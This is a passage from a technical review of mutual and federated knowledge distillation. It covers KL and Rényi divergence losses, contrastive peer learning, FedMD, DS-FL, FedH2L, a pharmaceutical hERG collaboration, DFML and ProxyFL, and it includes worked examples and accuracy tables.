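There is little direct evidence on the best temperature for peers. *Online Knowledge Distillation via Mutual Contrastive Learning for Visual Recognition* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2022) took a temperature of 3 from an earlier method. *Model and Feature Diversity for Bayesian Neural Networks in Mutual Learning* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used 3 on the CIFAR datasets and 1 on ImageNet. Peers improved at both temperatures, but these experiments changed too many other things to show how much the temperature mattered.

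### The direction of the divergence

In the three-class example, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the peer as the target, is 0.109 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is 0.097. The reverse divergence has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

at temperature 1, which comes to (0.168, −0.158, −0.010) here. That is nearly the same pull as (0.2, −0.2, 0).

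Zhang and colleagues write that their one-directional loss and a symmetric one performed equally well, but they give no figures. They also leave unclear which symmetric loss they tested. They call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two, but their formula adds $\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$ to itself. Presumably one of the terms should have been $\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)$.

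The direction matters much more when the student has almost ruled out a class that the peer considers possible. For example, if the student predicts (0.999, 0.001) over two classes and the peer predicts (0.8, 0.2), the gradient for the second class is −0.199 with the peer as the target. In the reverse direction it is −0.0055, about 36 times weaker, because the formula multiplies by the student's probability for that class, which is only 0.001.

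Two networks trained on the same labelled images probably don't disagree like this very often, which may be why Zhang and colleagues saw no difference. Networks from two hospitals with different patients could easily disagree this way. A hospital whose network overlooks a disease would want the usual direction, with the peer as the target, because the reverse would barely correct the network. But the usual direction also exposes the hospital to errors from a peer that wrongly suggests a disease.

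### The strength of the pull

A weight $\lambda$ on the peer term scales its gradient. For the correct class in the example, the total is $-0.3+0.2\lambda$. Above $\lambda = 1.5$ it turns positive, and the peer makes the student less confident in the right answer. At temperature 1 the combined loss is lowest at

$$p = \frac{y+\lambda q}{1+\lambda},$$

so a large weight lets the peer nearly replace the label. The weight can also change during training, as in codistillation, where it stays at zero through the burn-in period.

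Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Divergence Deep Mutual Learning*, adjust the pull by changing the divergence instead. The Rényi divergence has an adjustable order $a$:

$$D_a(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_c q_c^{\,a}\,p_c^{\,1-a}.$$

It approaches KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1 and never falls as $a$ rises. Differentiating it at temperature 1 gives

$$\frac{\partial D_a(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{q_k^{\,a}\,p_k^{\,1-a}}{\sum_c q_c^{\,a}\,p_c^{\,1-a}}.$$

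This has the same form as the KL gradient, but with a shifted target $r$ in place of the peer's prediction. At order 0.5 the target lies between the student and the peer, and in the example the pull is (0.093, −0.090, −0.003), about half that of KL. At order 2 the target lies beyond the peer, at (0.284, 0.636, 0.080), and the pull is (0.416, −0.436, 0.020), about twice that of KL. This pull outweighs the label and lowers the student's confidence in the correct class. When the two predictions are close, order $a$ acts almost exactly like KL with a weight of $a$.

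Huang and colleagues trained pairs of identical architectures. The table gives the average accuracy of the two peers on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

| Architecture | Alone | Order 0.5 | KL | Order 1.5 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.6 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| VGG-16 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

The best Rényi order beat KL by 1.2 points for ResNet-34 and 0.4 for VGG-16, but KL did better for GoogLeNet. On CIFAR-10, no order beat KL by more than 0.3 points.

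On DTD, a set of photographs of textures, whether a peer helped depended on the order. A YoloV3 network trained alone reached 68.95%. With a peer, the two networks reached 66.07% and 67.02% at order 0.5, and 70.91% and 71.72% at order 1.5. Oddly, a weak pull did worse than both no pull and a strong one. Chance may be part of the reason, and the paper's margins of error don't rule it out because they measure variation over the last few passes through the data, not between separate training runs.

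These comparisons also favor the Rényi divergence, because the researchers tried three orders of it on the test images but only one KL setting. For text classification they chose the order using held-out training data, which is fairer. The gains over training alone ranged from nothing, for a tiny model sorting questions by topic, to about two points, for a larger one sorting news articles. The experiments lack an obvious comparison with KL at a weight of 1.5 or 2. The two losses are so similar for nearby predictions that a heavier weight might produce much of the same gain.

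Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gradient for this kind of training, using a constant learning rate chosen for the length of the run. The bound falls as training goes on, but only to a fixed level above zero. Each network is learning to match peers that are also changing. They suggest that this continual change helps networks escape narrow minima, though the proof doesn't establish that.

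### Matching what happens inside the networks

Peers can also compare *features*, the intermediate values from which a network computes its logits. Training peers to match each other's features directly is a poor choice. It removed most of the benefit of mutual learning in Zhang and colleagues' pedestrian test, and Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made the networks nearly identical.

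Pham and colleagues therefore pushed the peers' parameters and features apart instead, while matching their predictions through KL divergence. They used Bayesian networks, in which each parameter is a probability distribution rather than a single number. Parameters and features each get an extra loss term of the form $\log(1+e^{-D})$, where $D$ is the distance between the peers. The push weakens as $D$ grows, so it can't dominate training.

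Two ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100 averaged 65.40% accuracy without a peer and 68.44% with ordinary mutual learning, a gain of about three points from matching each other's predictions. Adding a loss term that pushed their parameters apart raised the average to 69.00%, and one that pushed their features apart raised it to 68.81%. Using both terms raised it to 69.39%, about one point above ordinary mutual learning. Simply maximising the distance between features did not reliably help, so the researchers applied the feature term to a learned mixture of features from different depths.

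Yang and colleagues found a way to share features without making them equal. Their *mutual contrastive learning* compares relationships between images. Each network turns an image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. Training takes one image as an anchor, a second image of the same class, and $N$ images of other classes. Network $a$ embeds the anchor as $v_a^0$, and network $b$ embeds the others as $v_b^1$ (the same class) to $v_b^{N+1}$. The loss is

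$$L_{a\to b} = -\log\frac{\exp(v_a^0\cdot v_b^1/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N+1}\exp(v_a^0\cdot v_b^k/\tau)},$$

where the dot product measures similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is small when $a$'s embedding of a cat is close to $b$'s embedding of another cat and far from $b$'s embeddings of dogs and lorries. The networks also use KL divergence to match the resulting similarity probabilities. In the full version they do all this at several depths and learn which layers to compare.

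The next table separates the parts of the method for two peers of the same architecture on CIFAR-100.

| Training | ResNet-110 | WRN-40-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75.29 | 76.89 |
| Sharing predictions only | 77.13 | 78.64 |
| Contrastive terms within each network only | 77.35 | 77.66 |
| All contrastive terms | 79.05 | 79.84 |
| All contrastive terms and predictions | 79.48 | 80.96 |

The contrastive terms helped more than sharing predictions, but part of their benefit came from contrastive learning within each network, which doesn't involve peers. For ResNet-110, this accounts for 2.1 of the 3.8 points that the contrastive terms added, and exchange between the networks accounts for the other 1.7. For WRN-40-2, exchange accounts for 2.2 of the 3.0 points.

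The choice of loss also affected which network gained. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues paired a ResNet-50 with ShuffleNetV2, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Under ordinary mutual learning, the small network's accuracy rose from 64.25% to 65.34%, while the large one's fell from 76.28% to 75.46%. With the full contrastive method both improved, to 66.44% and 76.57%. Earlier methods of sharing predictions or features all left the ResNet-50 in this pairing less accurate than when it trained alone, so a participant with a strong network may lose accuracy by training with a much weaker peer.

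The contrastive method also made the features more useful on other images. When the researchers froze a WRN-40-2 trained on CIFAR-100 and reused its features on a different set of photographs, it scored 62.11% after training alone, 61.02% after mutual learning and 67.86% after the contrastive method. Training two ResNet-50s with this method took 20 minutes per pass over ImageNet, compared with 14 for training them separately. Organisations would also need class labels for the images on which the networks are compared, which matching predictions does not require.

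### Several peers or one average

With several peers, a student can match each one separately or match their average. Zhang and colleagues found that the average did worse, which is surprising because the two losses have the same gradient. Suppose $m$ fixed peers predict $p_1,\dots,p_m$, with mean $\bar p$, and write $H(p)$ for the entropy $H(p,p)$. Then

$$\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^m \mathrm{KL}(p_l\,\|\,p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c\log p_c - \frac1m\sum_l H(p_l) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p) + \Big[H(\bar p)-\frac1m\sum_l H(p_l)\Big].$$

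The bracket doesn't contain the student's prediction $p$, so it has no effect on training. At temperature 1, both losses have the gradient $p_k-\bar p_k$. The inovex article works through the same algebra.

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by saying that averaging makes the target more peaked at the true class. This cannot be right for a mean of probabilities, which gives the true class exactly the average of what the peers give it. The mean's entropy is also at least the average of the peers' entropies, because setting $p=\bar p$ in the equation turns the bracket into an average of KL divergences, which can't be negative. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues report an entropy of 0.2805 with separate peers and 0.1562 with the averaged teacher, but they don't make clear whether these figures describe the targets or the trained networks' own predictions. In either case, something other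 than the published formulas must have differed between the two runs.

The code may have averaged logits instead of probabilities. For the pneumonia image, the two hospitals' predictions have an average entropy of 0.61. Averaging their probabilities gives pneumonia 0.776 and an entropy of 0.68, while averaging their logits gives pneumonia 0.838 and an entropy of 0.55. When peers confidently agree on the top class, averaging logits typically produces the kind of peaked target that Zhang and colleagues describe. Reversing the KL divergence has the same effect, because the prediction with the lowest average reversed divergence from the peers is the one with their averaged logits.

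Another possibility is that the average included the student's own prediction. With $K$ networks, this would multiply the peer gradient by $(K-1)/K$, making it one third weaker in a group of three. The student would then follow the labels more closely and end up more confident, as reported. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues does include the student in the sum, but divides by $K-1$. The target then adds up to more than 1, but the slip is harmless if the code holds the target fixed, because the student's contribution cancels exactly out of the gradient.

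Chance could also have played a part, since the score of the same MobileNet trained alone differed by four points between the preprint and the published paper. The cause is hard to determine from Zhang and colleagues' public code, because its instructions list scripts for mutual and independent training but none for the averaged teacher. Averaged logits seem the most likely explanation, since they would account for both the peaked target and the lower score.

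Other results give no general reason to avoid a combined target. *Online Knowledge Distillation via Collaborative Learning* describes KDCL, which builds one soft target from several models. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, KDCL beat ordinary mutual learning for seven of nine architectures when two copies trained together. With three copies, it did worse for all six architectures tested, but by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. KDCL also weights its models unequally and gives each one differently distorted images, so these tests don't isolate the effect of averaging.

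The equivalence reduces how much data organisations need to exchange. A server can send every hospital the same mean prediction for each public image, and each hospital can subtract its own share to recover the mean of the others. Training on this mean works as well as training on the separate predictions, provided that the loss is KL divergence with the peers as targets and every peer has the same weight. If training uses a raised temperature, the hospitals must soften their predictions before the server averages them, because the mean of the softened predictions can't be calculated from the mean of the ordinary ones. The equivalence fails for the Rényi divergence because its logarithm is outside the sum, so the loss depends on each peer's full prediction.

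## Exchanging predictions on a shared public dataset

In deep mutual learning, the networks compare predictions on the labelled images they train on. Hospitals can't do this with private X-rays they aren't able to share, but they can all run their networks on the same public X-rays and compare those predictions. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) sets out the basic procedure. Later methods mostly change the public data or what the participants send.

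### A round of FedMD

FedMD needs a large public dataset with labels, and each participant also has a small private dataset. Each participant first trains its network on the public data until it stops improving, and then on its own private data. The participants then repeat five steps:

1. The server picks a random sample of the public inputs. Each participant runs its network on them and sends the logits to the server.
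2. For each input $x$, the server averages the logits of all $m$ participants: $\bar z(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k z_k(x)$.
3. Every participant downloads the averages.
4. Each participant trains its network on the public inputs to bring its logits closer to the averages.
5. Each participant trains again on its private data for a few passes.

The average logits for the two hospitals' pneumonia image are 3.2 for pneumonia, 1.0 for fluid and 0.7 for healthy, which correspond to probabilities of 0.838, 0.093 and 0.069. Step 4 would make hospital B's network more confident of pneumonia and hospital A's slightly less confident. This step does not use the image's label, because FedMD uses public labels only before the exchange begins.

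Step 4 pulls all the networks towards the same predictions, and step 5 pulls each one back towards its own participant's data. Li and Wang found that a network's accuracy sometimes dropped and then recovered within a couple of rounds. Fewer passes in step 5 and larger batches in step 4 made training steadier.

### Gains in the original experiments

Li and Wang simulated ten participants, each with a different convolutional network, and used 5,000 public images per round. In one pair of experiments, the public images were MNIST digits and the private ones were handwritten letters from FEMNIST, a collection sorted by writer. In the other pair, the public images came from CIFAR-10 and the private ones from CIFAR-100. The last column of the table shows the range of accuracies, in per cent, that the ten networks reached when they trained on all ten participants' private data.

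| Public data | Each participant's private data | Private images per class | Pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random letters, a to f | 3 | 87.5–90.3 |
| MNIST | Letters by a single writer | about 20 | 82.5–90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random images from six classes | 3 | 77.8–84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | One kind of object from each of six groups | 20 | 47.8–59.1 |

The task in the last row was the hardest. For example, a participant might have trained on wolves but no other large carnivores, and then have to classify lions as large carnivores too.

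Li and Wang report that collaboration raised accuracy by 20% on average and usually brought the networks to within a few per cent of the pooled baseline. They don't say whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points, and they show the accuracies before and after only as curves. A network that finished at 78% would have started at 58% if the gain was 20 percentage points, or at 65% if it was relative. The comparison is fair in either case, because the starting accuracy already includes everything a participant could learn alone from the public data and its own.

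The public images showed none of the private classes. In the third experiment, the private classes were apples, babies, chairs, porcupines, seas and sunflowers, while the public dataset, CIFAR-10, contains only vehicles and other animals. A network could pass on what it had learned about chairs only through the "chair" scores it gave to pictures of things like cats and lorries. Hinton and colleagues' student network learned to recognise 3s in the same way.

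The gains also depended on the participants' networks. In the last experiment, the simplest network had the lowest accuracy when trained on pooled data, 47.8%, yet it consistently did better with FedMD and was usually among the best in the group. Li and Wang don't explain this, but one possible reason is that pooled training gave it only labels, while the exchange gave it soft predictions from nine mostly stronger networks. Li and Wang also found that adding some much weaker networks with equal weight made the others less accurate, so they recommend giving weak networks less weight.

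### Public data without labels

Unlabelled public images are easier to find than public images with the right labels. *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (Itahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for labels on the public data. In its method, DS-FL, participants train only on their private data before the first exchange. They then make predictions on a random batch of unlabelled public inputs, and the averaged predictions serve as the labels. The server also trains its own model on these averages.

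Averages become vague when participants have very different data. Itahara and colleagues divided MNIST among 100 participants so that most had only one or two kinds of digit. Early in training, the averaged predictions had an entropy above 2.0, where 2.3 means that all ten digits are equally likely. DS-FL therefore sharpens the average $\bar p$ before sending it out:

$$\tilde p_c = \frac{\exp(\bar p_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar p_j/T)}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

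This applies softmax to probabilities instead of logits. The two hospitals' average of 0.776, 0.090 and 0.134 becomes 0.997, 0.001 and 0.002, which is almost a plain label. Sharpening also nearly erases differences between unlikely classes. If the average gives one wrong class 1% and another 0.1%, sharpening reduces the ratio between them from 10 to 1.09. In Hinton and colleagues' work, such differences carried much of the useful information. Itahara and colleagues argue that a vague average is a different case, because it may obscure even the correct class.

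Across two image datasets and two text datasets, DS-FL matched or beat parameter averaging with up to 99% less traffic. Sharpening the averaged predictions cut traffic by up to 75% compared with averaging them alone. The conditions were favourable because the public and private examples came from the same dataset. Itahara and colleagues measured the accuracy of the server's model, so their results don't show which participants gained.

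### What a round costs to send

Suppose participants compare predictions on 5,000 public inputs with 100 classes, and each score takes 4 bytes. One participant then sends

$$5{,}000 \times 100 \times 4 = 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or 2 MB, and downloads averages of the same size. The small ResNet-32 from the mutual learning experiments has 0.5 million parameters and also takes 2 MB, so sending predictions would save nothing. The wide WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters and takes 146 MB, which is 73 times as much. Sending its predictions would cost as much as sending the network only if the participants used 365,000 public inputs per round.

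Total traffic also depends on the number of rounds. In *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation*, Sattler, Marban and colleagues (2020) divided CIFAR-10 among 20 participants and used 80,000 unlabelled photographs from STL-10 as public data. The table shows how many megabytes a participant uploaded before the shared VGG-16 model reached a target accuracy.

| Class frequencies across participants | Target | Parameter averaging | Full soft predictions | Compressed predictions |
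|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 80% | 671 | 32.0 | 0.47 |
| Uneven | 78% | 1,281 | 28.8 | 0.37 |
| Very uneven | 48% | 2,929 | 25.6 | 0.35 |

One upload of VGG-16 takes 61 MB, and one full set of predictions takes 3.2 MB. In the first row, parameter averaging needed 11 rounds and full predictions needed 10, so nearly all the saving came from smaller messages. In the last row, parameter averaging needed 48 rounds and full predictions needed 8, so predictions also saved traffic by reaching the target sooner. That target was only 48%, because both methods perform much worse when participants have very different data.

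The last column shows the researchers' own method, *compressed federated distillation*. Each participant sends only its top class for each image, which takes about 3.3 bits for ten classes instead of 320. The hospitals' top classes added nothing to the label on the pneumonia image, but STL-10's images have no labels, so a top class is new information. Averaging the top classes from several participants still gives a soft prediction. In preliminary tests, halving the precision of the predictions did less harm than halving the number of public images. With 51,200 images, sending only the top class gave the highest accuracy, perhaps because the coarser targets act as regularisation.

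Participants reduce communication further by sending only the answers that have changed since the previous round. The server then trains its own model on the averages and sends out that model's top answers, so that a participant who misses some rounds still benefits from them. However, with AlexNet as the shared model and nearly equal class frequencies, training with compression in both directions did not reach the 68% target within 50 rounds, while training with only the uploads compressed did. *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (2025) describes a related way to reduce communication in DS-FL. Predictions on the same input often change little between rounds, so the server and participants store them and reuse them for a fixed period.

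Sattler and colleagues don't count the data sent to distribute the public images, reasoning that participants can download them long before training. At CIFAR-10's resolution, 80,000 uncompressed images take about 246 MB, far more than all the predictions in the table. Few researchers report traffic in enough detail for a fair comparison. Freire and colleagues found that only 9 of the 51 studies they reviewed reported it in bytes.

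### When participants lack some of the classes

A public dataset can contain classes that some participants have never seen. Suppose ten hospitals run their networks on a public X-ray of tuberculosis, but only two of them have treated the disease. Those two hospitals' networks give tuberculosis a probability of 90% and pneumonia 8%, while the other eight give tuberculosis 5% and pneumonia 85%. The equal average is 22% for tuberculosis and 70% for pneumonia, so the exchange would train the two correct networks towards the wrong answer. DS-FL's sharpening would worsen this by raising pneumonia to 99%.

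Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, analyse this problem mathematically. They compare the averaged prediction with that of an ideal model, the one with the lowest average loss on all participants' data. For $M$ participants with equal weights, the mean squared difference between the two is at most

$$B^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the random error in each participant's predictions, $\rho$ on the correlation between those errors, and $B$ on the systematic error that remains after averaging. Adding participants reduces only the final fraction. If $\rho$ is 0.2, going from two participants to ten lowers the factor in brackets from 0.6 to 0.28, but it stays above 0.2 however many participants join. The systematic error doesn't shrink if the new participants lack the same classes as the old ones.

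Kovalchuk and colleagues also prove that training towards the average brings a network close to the best achievable result, with a remaining gap that depends on the error in the average. Their proof assumes that all the networks have the same size, which the method doesn't require. In their experiments, giving less weight to participants' predictions on inputs unfamiliar to them helped most when the participants' data differed widely, and made little difference when the data were similar.

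All 51 studies in Freire and colleagues' 2026 review report an improvement over parameter averaging, and the improvements tend to be largest on the most uneven data. But parameter averaging works poorly on such data, so a method can beat it and still leave participants worse off than if they had trained alone. The experiments were also small, with a median of ten participants and MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the most common datasets.

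### How similar the public data must be

Participants can learn from one another only where their networks' predictions on the public inputs differ informatively. If two hospitals' networks disagree about faint fractures but the public X-rays show only healthy lungs, exchanging predictions may teach them very little about fractures. Li and Wang showed that the public images need not contain the private classes, and Sattler and colleagues showed that photographs from a different collection can work. Neither study varied how closely the public data matched the private data while keeping the task the same, so neither shows how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

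Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, 43 claim that better shared inputs lead to better results, but only 14 support the claim with an experiment or a correlation. None measures how much accuracy changes with the quality of the inputs. The number of inputs has a clearer effect. Sattler and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on how many public images they used. Selecting the images on which the model was least certain was little better than choosing at random.

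For some tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases, no suitable public dataset exists. Participants could instead build one from their own data. In *FedH2L* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), each participant contributes a small, labelled part of its dataset, typically 10%, which everyone may see. Hospitals could do this only with images they have permission to release.

FedH2L has no server. Each participant first trains on its own data and on the shared examples. It then sends the others its soft predictions on a batch of the examples it contributed, together with its accuracy on them. The others train to match both the predictions and the labels, and they give more weight to predictions from accurate participants.

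What a participant learns from its peers can conflict with what it learns from its own data. FedH2L checks for this by comparing the two gradients, $g_{\text{own}}$ and $g_{\text{peer}}$. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps with the peers' data would hurt on the participant's own. The method then removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{peer}} - \frac{g_{\text{peer}}\cdot g_{\text{own}}}{\|g_{\text{own}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{own}}.$$

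For example, in a network with two parameters, if $g_{\text{own}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{peer}} = (-1, 2)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 2)$. A small enough step in that direction leaves the loss on the participant's own data almost unchanged.

The researchers tested FedH2L on Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday object. Four participants each had one style of image and a different network. The table shows each participant's accuracy, in per cent, on its own style. The "shared examples" column is for ordinary training on a participant's own data plus everyone's shared examples, without exchanging predictions.

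| Participant's images | Alone | Shared examples | FedMD | FedH2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 57.1 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 |
| Clip art | 78.5 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| Product photographs | 79.4 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 80.8 |
| Everyday photographs | 63.3 | 64.9 | 59.4 | 70.3 |

With FedMD, all four participants did worse on their own kind of image than when they trained alone. With FedH2L, three did better and the clip-art participant did two points worse. Each test set contained only a few hundred images, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The seven-point gain for everyday photographs is more convincing. The FedMD results come from researchers who were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned FedMD as carefully as their own.

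All the methods helped much more on the other participants' styles. Averaged over all four styles, accuracy rose from 47.6% for training alone to 57.0% with FedMD, 59.2% with the shared examples and 64.9% with FedH2L. The shared examples therefore gave about two thirds of FedH2L's gain without any distillation. On PACS, a similar dataset with seven kinds of object, the shared examples raised average accuracy from 60.5% to 77.0%, and FedH2L reached only 77.3%. Participants who can share labelled examples should try ordinary training on them before setting up an exchange of predictions.

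### A collaboration between drug companies

Drug companies' measurements of how compounds behave in the body are valuable to one another, but confidentiality and intellectual property prevent them from merging the data, as *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* explains. This gives them a strong reason to exchange predictions instead. In FLuID ("federated learning using information distillation"), a method published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, eight companies trained private models, used them to label a shared public dataset and combined the labels. Sabnis and Delaunois (2025) describe the method in *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* on behalf of UCB, one of the participating companies.

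*From Private Data to Shared Knowledge* (Hanser, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail about what appears to be the same collaboration. The models predicted whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells. Drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Each company had between 3,000 and 70,000 private measurements.

The researchers took a million compounds at random from PubChem, an open database of about 100 million, and removed those that were too similar to others. This left 350,000 compounds spread fairly evenly over the range of known chemistry. All eight models labelled them, and each model's prediction counted for more on compounds close to its own training data. The researchers then kept only the compounds with the most confident labels, in equal numbers for each class, which left 22,000 for training a new "student" model.

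Up to this point, the private models teach the student but don't learn from it or from one another, and there is no second round. This part of the project is therefore ordinary distillation with eight teachers rather than peer distillation. A company gains only if it uses the student or adds the newly labelled compounds to its own training data.

On an external test of about 4,500 compounds, the student did better than all eight private models. Its performance levelled off after about four teachers, and leaving out any single company made little difference. The test may have favoured the student, though, because it was trained and tested on compounds from public sources, whereas the companies' models had trained on private ones.

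A second test was closer to what a company would want to know. The researchers trained "hybrid" models on the labelled public compounds combined with other public data and the private data of three companies. They tested these models, and models trained only on private data, on compounds developed after the collaboration had collected its data. The hybrid models did better, mainly because they caught more of the compounds that block hERG. However, Hanser and colleagues show only the average trend, so one of the three companies could have gained nothing or lost accuracy.

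Exchanging predictions on public data can reveal something about the private data, a risk that *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) examines. Sabnis and Delaunois's claim that the process ensures complete privacy is therefore too strong.

An undated abstract by Guha and colleagues describes a similar project in which 11 companies labelled about 133,000 public compounds. The task was to predict how widely a drug spreads through a rat's body. On an external test, the student's typical error was 0.51, while the errors of the companies' own models ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. Switching to the student would therefore have improved accuracy for the company with the weakest model but reduced it for the company with the best.

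## Exchanging models or class averages when there is no public dataset

When no suitable public dataset exists, a participant can receive a peer's whole model and run it on private inputs. In codistillation, the two groups of GPUs did this with each other's checkpoints. If hospital B sends its network to hospital A, A can run it on every X-ray it holds and train its own network to match the outputs of B's network. These inputs are highly relevant because they come from A's own patients.

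A's images also have labels, so A can check how well B's network does on them before learning from it. Kuttivelil and Obraczka (2026), in *SPADE-KD*, build this check into the loss. Participant $i$ multiplies the distillation loss from peer $k$ by

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{L_i}{L_i + L_k},$$

where $L_i$ and $L_k$ are the label losses of the two models on participant $i$'s data. If A's network has a loss of 0.6 and B's has 0.2, the factor is 0.75. With the losses swapped, it is 0.25. The comparison is fair only on images that A's network has not trained on, since a network that has memorised its training images has a misleadingly low loss on them.

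B has to disclose its model so that A can run it on these relevant inputs. This may expose individual training examples, which networks can memorise. Kalra, Wen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Decentralized Federated Learning through Proxy Model Sharing* that a model's structure can also expose proprietary work and help attackers. A risks learning from poor predictions, because B's training data may have included nothing like some of A's inputs, such as images of a disease that B has never treated. If instead A has never treated the disease, it has no images of it to run through B's network. It can then learn about the disease only indirectly, from the network's outputs on other images, as with the missing 3s in Hinton and colleagues' experiment.

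### Sending whole models

Khalil, Estiri and colleagues (2024), in *DFML*, describe decentralised federated mutual learning, which needs neither a server nor public data. One round works like this:

1. One randomly chosen participant becomes the aggregator, and a random half of the participants become senders.
2. Each of them trains its own model on its private data.
3. The senders send their models to the aggregator.
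4. The aggregator runs all the models on its own private data and trains them together for ten passes.
5. The aggregator returns the updated models to the senders.

In step 4, model $n$ has the loss

$$L_n = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \sum_{q\neq n} \frac{\Phi_q}{\sum_{u\neq n}\Phi_u}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_q\,\|\,p_n),$$

where $\Phi_q$ is the number of parameters in model $q$, so larger models have more influence as teachers.

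The label term differs from ordinary cross-entropy because the aggregator may lack some classes, and ordinary cross-entropy would then teach every incoming model that those classes never occur. DFML prevents this by multiplying each class's term in the softmax denominator by that class's share of the aggregator's data. Suppose the aggregator has equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy images but none of fluid, and hospital A's network gives a pneumonia image logits of 4 for pneumonia, 2 for fluid and 0 for healthy. With the classes in that order, ordinary cross-entropy has the gradient (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016), which lowers the fluid score much more than the healthy score. The modified loss has the gradient (−0.018, 0, 0.018), which does not directly change the fluid score.

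The weight $\alpha$ rises and falls over the rounds between 0 and a maximum of 0.8 to 1. When it is low, the models fit the aggregator's data and lose some of what they learned elsewhere, which they recover from one another when $\alpha$ is high. Each participant therefore keeps a separate copy of its model from the rounds with the highest $\alpha$. Keeping $\alpha$ at 1 throughout gave the worst results, because without labels the models learned one another's mistakes.

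Khalil and colleagues tested DFML with 10, 50 and 100 participants on six sets of photographs, none of them medical. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images from all classes when class frequencies differed widely between participants.

| Dataset and participants | Networks | Parameter averaging | Best other method | DFML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50 | Identical | 43.2 | 43.8 | 46.4 |
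| CIFAR-100, 50 | Simple networks of five widths | 27.0 | 33.0 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | ResNets of five widths | 28.8 | 34.9 | 46.3 |
| Caltech101, 10 | EfficientNets of five sizes | 30.9 | – | 65.7 |

In the first row, the best other method is Def-KT, an earlier form of mutual learning without a server. In the next two, it is a method that averages the overlapping parts of networks with different widths. DFML's lead is much larger when the networks differ, but much of that is because parameter averaging can combine only models of the same design, so each participant learns from about a fifth of the others. With identical networks, DFML beat parameter averaging by only one to three points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

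In DFML, models also learn from labels as well as through distillation. A sender's model trains on the aggregator's labelled data, so over many rounds it learns directly from many participants' examples. Distillation makes the exchange much more efficient, since training took about ten times the resources when Khalil and colleagues removed the distillation term and kept the labels.

The experiments have no local-only baseline, so they don't show whether any participant would have done better alone. Khalil and colleagues did measure accuracy on each participant's own kind of data. DFML generally beat parameter averaging on this measure too, but did slightly worse when CIFAR-10 data was split unevenly among ten participants. Kuttivelil and Obraczka object that such joint training can harm an individual participant when participants' data differ enough. The computing demands are also heavy,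 since an aggregator has to hold and train 26 models when there are 50 participants.

### Sharing a small model and keeping the main one private

Hospitals that don't want to disclose their main models can share smaller ones. In ProxyFL, the method that Kalra and colleagues propose, each participant has a private model of any design and a *proxy*, a usually smaller model with an architecture common to all participants. A round has three steps:

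1. The participant trains both models on its private data. Each learns from the labels and from the other's soft predictions, as in deep mutual learning. The participant adds random noise to the proxy's updates to protect its data, but trains the private model without noise.
2. It sends the proxy to a peer and receives a proxy from a peer.
3. It replaces its old proxy with the new one, or with a weighted average if several arrive.

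In the next round, the new proxy runs on the participant's private inputs, and the private model learns from its outputs, which reflect the proxy's training elsewhere. In the experiments, each participant received only one proxy per round, so the proxies were never averaged. Each proxy moved from one participant to the next and was trained by each in turn.

The first tests of ProxyFL used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with eight participants, each with 1,000 to 3,000 images skewed toward one class. Its private models did better than those from every other method except training on pooled data. In an MNIST test with four different private architectures, all four did better than when trained alone, and the weaker ones improved most.

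Two further tests used medical images. In one, Kalra and colleagues divided the training images from Kvasir, a set of 8,000 endoscopy images in eight classes, among eight simulated participants. ProxyFL's private models performed better than those of federated mutual learning (FML), an earlier method in which a server averages the small models. The other test, which also appears in the 2023 *Nature Communications* version of the paper, used images of lymph-node tissue from four real hospitals to detect whether breast cancer had spread. Each hospital had between 2,300 and 3,000 training images, and every model was a ResNet-18.

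| Training | Accuracy (%) | Noise in training the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 73.4 | Yes |
| Passing one model from hospital to hospital | 76.9 | Yes |
| FML | 77.4 | No |
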